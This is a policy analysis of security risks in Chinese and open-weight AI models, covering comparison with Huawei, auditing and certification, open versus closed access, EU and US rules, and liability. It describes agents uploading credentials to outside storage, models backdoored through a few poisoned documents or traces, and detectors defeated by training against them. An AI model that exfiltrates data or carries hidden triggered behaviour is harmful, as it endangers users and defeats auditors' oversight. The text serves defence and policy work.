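The chairmen compare Chinese models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. In 2012, the House Intelligence Committee warned that this equipment threatened American networks. Phone companies, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it.

Chinese models have spread for the same reasons, but a downloaded model depends less on its maker than a mobile phone mast does. Network equipment carries live traffic, and its maker normally supplies software updates for years. The maker could add something harmful long after the sale, or stop supplying parts. Downloaded weights need no connection to their developer, who can't change them or switch them off. The committees accept that running a Chinese model on American servers substantially reduces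 the risk of sending users' data to China. A company that sends its requests to a developer's servers in China is much closer to the position of a Huawei customer.

However, an agent can open connections itself. The *SilentCall* agents uploaded credentials to outside storage without any contact with the model's developer. Running the weights on American servers protects against this only if the company also controls where the agent can send data.

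Replacing a model also seems far easier than replacing masts, which takes engineers several years. By its own estimate, DoorDash could need up to six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but could switch most of its other uses almost immediately. A company that has fine-tuned a model would have to repeat both the training and the tests.

Models are harder to trace than telecom equipment. An engineer can find a radio on a tower, but as the chairmen point out, anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it into another product. Composer's customers had no weights to examine and learned about Kimi only because somebody noticed. So a congressional ban on models might be easier to comply with than the ban on Huawei, but much harder to enforce.

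Britain tried inspecting Huawei's products instead of banning them. From 2010, a centre funded by Huawei examined the company's equipment and source code, and from 2014 a board that included British security officials oversaw its work. In 2018, the board reported that it could give only limited assurance that the risks to national security were under control. Among other difficulties, inspectors could not confirm that the code they had read was the code running in the networks, the problem that Wheeler's method addresses. In 2020, after American sanctions disrupted Huawei's supply of chips, the British government ordered phone companies to remove its equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Inspecting a model is harder in one respect, because people cannot read its weights as they can read source code.

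### The case for testing every model

One argument for testing all models, whatever their origin, is that almost anyone can introduce hidden behaviour through most of the known routes. A careless American developer, a dishonest data vendor and a hostile government could all produce the same poisoned weights, and a good test should work regardless of which of them did. Testing every model also gives no one a reason to hide where a model came from.

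The economic argument is stronger still. Let $p$ be the chance that a model is bad, $d$ the chance that an audit would find the fault, and $L$ the loss that finding it would prevent. An audit that costs $c$ is worth buying only if

$$c<p\,d\,L.$$

In an invented example, if a model has a 0.1% chance of being bad, an audit catches half of bad models and a bad model would cost the furniture retailer $1 million, the audit is worth $500 to the retailer. That might pay for an afternoon of an expert's time. But if $n$ companies use the same base model, an audit is worth $n$ times as much to them together, so 200 of them could justify spending $100,000. No single company has a reason to spend that much, which is the usual argument for a shared auditor or a public certification body. In TrojAI's final report, Reese and colleagues also call for testing bodies.

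Such a body could obtain things a small customer can't, including the developer's training data and checkpoints. It could train a benign twin for comparison or pay to repeat part of the training run.

A certifier would have difficulty deciding what its certificate should state. It could honestly write that a file with a given hash descends from a named parent model, resisted a given share of hijacking attempts and raised no alarm in three scanners. Many buyers would take this to mean that the model has no backdoor, which the certifier could not honestly claim.

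The certificate would also no longer apply once the model was fine-tuned. No certification body could closely examine the hundreds of thousands of fine-tuned models and adapters already on Hugging Face, so the retailer would still have to test its own agent.

Attackers would study the tests as well. Khilar made a detector fail by adding its score to the training objective, and anyone could do the same with a certifier's published scanner. The certifier would therefore need to keep some of its methods secret, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether they work. A government could still test auditors by sending each one a mix of clean models and ones with planted backdoors, as NIST did with the TrojAI teams, and publishing how many backdoors each auditor caught and how many false alarms it raised.

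Independence is also a problem. Developers who choose and pay their auditors will tend to prefer lenient ones. Government bodies have their own interests, as CAISI's 2025 announcement about DeepSeek illustrates. Results from several bodies in different countries would be more convincing, particularly if they agreed about a foreign model that one of them would like to see fail.

### Open weights and what a closed service lets a customer check

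Defenders of open weights can point out that most of the checks in the preceding sections work only if the builder has a copy of the model. With a downloaded model, the retailer can compare hashes, run scanners, sample at high temperature, and cut off network access. It can keep the same weights for years, so earlier test results still apply to the model it is running. It can also scan the same file again when better scanners appear. Because thousands of other people have an identical copy, one researcher who finds a trigger can warn all of them.

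A customer of a closed service sends text to a company's servers and gets text back. The customer can test the model's behaviour as thoroughly as their budget allows and monitor the tool calls it makes, but can't hash or scan the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a classifier can contain a backdoor that no practical test will find with only this kind of access.

The customer also can't be sure that next week's model will be the same as this week's. Many providers promise that a version with a dated name will stay fixed, but the customer can't check this directly. The customer could send the same 1,000 prompts every week and compare the first words of the responses. If 95% normally match and one week only 90% do, the drop is more than four standard errors, so something has probably changed. This test wouldn't show what had changed, and it would miss a change that affected only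 inputs containing a trigger.

A provider could offer better evidence without publishing its weights. Secure hardware can sign a statement that a model with a particular fingerprint produced an answer, so a customer could check that it was the model an auditor had examined. The customer would then be trusting the chip maker and the auditor as well as the provider.

Closed services do have some advantages. The customer has a contract and can usually take someone to court. When a provider learns of a flaw, it can fix it for all its customers in a day, whereas copies of a flawed open model stay in use for as long as people keep them. Warnings also spread slowly, as shown by the vulnerable model that people had built into 82 applications on Hugging Face.

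People can run tests on open weights but can't read them, and a company with one engineer may not manage even the tests. Freezing a model also doesn't disable a backdoor set to trigger on a certain date. The supply of free models may not last either. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, argues that China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable, and the committees note that new licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. The retailer's existing copy would keep working but gradually fall behind newer models.

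These positions are easier to reconcile than their supporters suggest, because they suit different buyers. A defence ministry has enemies who would work for years on one backdoor, and a single failure could kill people. No test will settle whether a model has a backdoor, so if the ministry suspects one developer even modestly more than another, that is a good reason to choose the other. The furniture retailer is an unlikely target for a foreign state. It has more to fear from a careless developer, a bad batch of traces or a hostile email from a customer, and the base model's country of origin is a poor guide to any of these risks. The retailer is probably better off with a model it can freeze, test and cut off from the network than with one from a country it trusts.

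### What the rules require

Laws and guidance can call for *disclosure* (a description of the model) or *testing* (measurements of what it does). They could also call for *proof* (evidence that an outsider can check without trusting the developer). The table sorts the main European and American measures into these categories.

| Measure | Status | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 | Disclosure |
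| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | In force since August 2025 | Disclosure, and testing by the developer |
| US defence act for 2026, section 1532 | In force | None of these; it excludes models by maker |
| US defence act for 2026, section 1533 | Framework due June 2027 | Testing by the Defense Department |
| US defence act for 2026, section 1513 | In force; requires a security framework | Security practices that the framework is to set |
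| China FIREWALL Act | Bill | None of these; it would exclude models by maker |
| Senate defence bill for 2027, section 1651 | Bill | None of these; it would exclude models by maker and descent |
| Joint guidance on AI data security, May 2025 | Voluntary | Provenance records, hashes and signatures |

Only the last row comes close to proof, and it covers just data integrity. The American NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that guidance with agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It advises organisations to track where their data came from and use hashes and digital signatures to detect changes. Like Carlini and colleagues' remedy, these checks don't help if the data was already bad when it was first hashed.

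The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements unless their models pose systemic risk, but they must still publish the summary. Developers of models already on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

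Even an honest summary would not reveal an attack that needs 250 documents, although the summary is the duty that sounds most useful to a worried builder. The European Commission's template requires model providers to list the main types of data, the names of large public datasets and, for text collected from the web, the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken. Small companies can list fewer domains. A reader could learn that a model was trained on a particular forum, but not which posts were used.

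The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A voluntary code of practice adds outside evaluators, with some exceptions. These rules come closest to an independent check, but they apply only to the largest models and focus on dangers such as help with weapons or large cyberattacks.

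A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider too. Guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025 put the dividing line at one-third of the computation used to train the original. A standard estimate of that computation, for a model with $N$ weights trained on $D$ tokens, is

$$C\approx 6ND.$$

A base model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens took about $7\times10^{23}$ operations, so the line is a third of that, about $2.4\times10^{23}$. Suppose the furniture retailer trains on its 4,000 traces three times, at 2,000 tokens each. That is 24 million tokens and about $1.2\times10^{18}$ operations, roughly 200,000 times too few to reach the line. Cursor said it used about three times as much computing as its base model took, which is nine times the line.

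Computation is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed, even if sparing the retailer the paperwork seems reasonable. Boisvert and colleagues planted a reliable backdoor with 100 poisoned traces in a dataset about as big as the retailer's. Someone could do the same, upload the resulting model and stay far below the compute threshold. Companies above the threshold have duties only for their own modification, so the Act doesn't require them to investigate the model they started with.

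American procurement law restricts AI from named companies. The main rule, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, requires the Defense Department to remove any AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent, High Flyer, and bars contractors from using it in their work for the department. The defense secretary can grant exceptions for research, testing, counterterrorism and essential missions. For other Chinese developers, the law only requires the secretary to consider a similar ban.

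The rule covers AI "developed by" DeepSeek and its successors, but doesn't specify whether that includes a model that an American company fine-tuned from DeepSeek's weights. The Senate's defence bill for 2027 would cover a longer list of developers, including Alibaba and Moonshot. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that section 1651 of the bill would also cover models substantially derived from theirs by fine-tuning, distillation, quantisation or merging.

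This closes an obvious loophole, but no available test could fully enforce it. Zhu and colleagues' method can recognise a fine-tuned descendant from its weights, but it treats a distilled student with its own starting weights as unrelated to its teacher, so the department would have to rely on what sellers disclosed. Including distillation also complicates origin, because by the bill's logic a Chinese model trained on the outputs of American models would be partly American. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* (2026) describes a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI that accuses Chinese companies of training models this way.

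The China FIREWALL Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced in the House on 1 October 2026, would extend the exclusion to the whole federal government and to software that relies on the banned models. Zhou notes that an American company could then lose government customers because of the base model inside its product. Another bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). As of mid-October, no federal rule stopped ordinary American businesses from using Chinese models.

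The 2026 defence act also begins to set up a system for testing models regardless of origin. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA* that section 1533 requires a standard assessment of the Defense Department's models, with scrutiny that depends on the risk of each use. The department must assess its major AI systems by January 2028. "Major" means at least 500 users a year, so a powerful system with a few dozen users might not be assessed. Section 1513 requires a security framework that covers data poisoning and tampering, which the department must then apply to contractors. Basumallik and colleagues doubt that the department will put security ahead of speed, since it said in a January 2026 memo that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment".

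The committees' proposed bill of materials would require only disclosure. That would have been enough in Cursor's case, because Anysphere knew which base model it had used. It would help less when a company downloads a renamed model in good faith and lists the wrong base model.

### Who pays when a small company can't check

If the furniture retailer's agent leaks customers' addresses, they will hold the retailer responsible. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Under European data protection law, the company that decides how to use personal data is likewise responsible for securing it, no matter who trained the software.

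The retailer would find it hard to pass the cost on to the model's developer. Common open-weight licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, supply a model "as is" and exclude the developer's liability as far as the law allows. A company that, like Airbnb or DoorDash, has no commercial agreement with the developer and pays it nothing has little basis for a contract claim. It would also have to show that the harm came from the base model and not from its own fine-tuning, which is difficult when the same weights contain both.

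Companies that sell fine-tuned agents in Europe also face the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software and is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court may presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control counts as a manufacturer. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product is still liable for that product. The directive covers injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but not a breach of privacy alone.

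Government suppliers face a different risk, that of breaking security terms they have agreed to. In *AI supply chain and security*, Freshfields notes that some defence contractors accepted earlier security terms without investing enough to understand and meet them, and expects something similar with AI. A small company that signs a promise not to use Chinese models might break it unknowingly, because many models have no documented parent.

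One way to divide liability is to assign each loss to whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. Only the retailer can cap refunds and restrict the order tool, so it should pay for losses that those limits would have prevented. Only the base model's developer could have screened the pretraining data, which suggests that it should be liable for some of the flaws in the weights. But a developer that earns nothing from downloads might stop publishing weights if every user could sue, and the retailer would then lose the models it is best able to test. Strict liability would also favour developers within reach of local courts, which would indirectly make country of origin count again.

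A narrower duty would be easier to defend. Developers could be liable for false statements about a model's parent, training data or test results, but not for every unknown flaw. The retailer can already include similar terms in its agreement with the fine-tuning contractor. The contractor would name the base model, hash the traces, and accept liability if an exact repeat of the run produced different weights. An honest contractor could agree to these terms at little cost.
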